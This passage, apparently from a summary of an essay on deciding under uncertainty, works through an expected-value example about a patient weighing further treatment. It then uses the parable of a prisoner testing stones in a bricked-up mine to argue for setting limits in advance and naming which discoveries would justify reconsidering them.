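Few patients are in that position. Suppose continuing treatment has a 2% chance of giving Joanne ten more years but will take away four good months at home. The expected gain is 2.4 months, so if she values every month equally, she should stop. If the chance were 5%, the expected gain would be six months and she should continue. She therefore needs to know the odds, unless she places no value on those four months.

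For less extreme cases, the essay suggests deciding in advance how much to risk. Its example is a prisoner in an abandoned mine with bricked-up exits and more stones than anyone could test in a lifetime. Testing each stone is painful, and each one that doesn't move makes escape less likely. The prisoner should decide on the largest number of stones worth testing, say 6,032, and keep hoping until reaching that number. The prisoner would then have no reason for regret, even after learning that the next stone would have moved.

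A limit like this saves the prisoner from agonising over every stone, but it doesn't change when the prisoner learns something new. It would be foolish to stop at stone 6,032 if the wall began to shift at stone 6,000, and pointless to go on to the limit after finding solid rock behind the bricks. It would be better to decide in advance which discoveries would justify reconsidering, and to ignore ordinary disappointments in the meantime.
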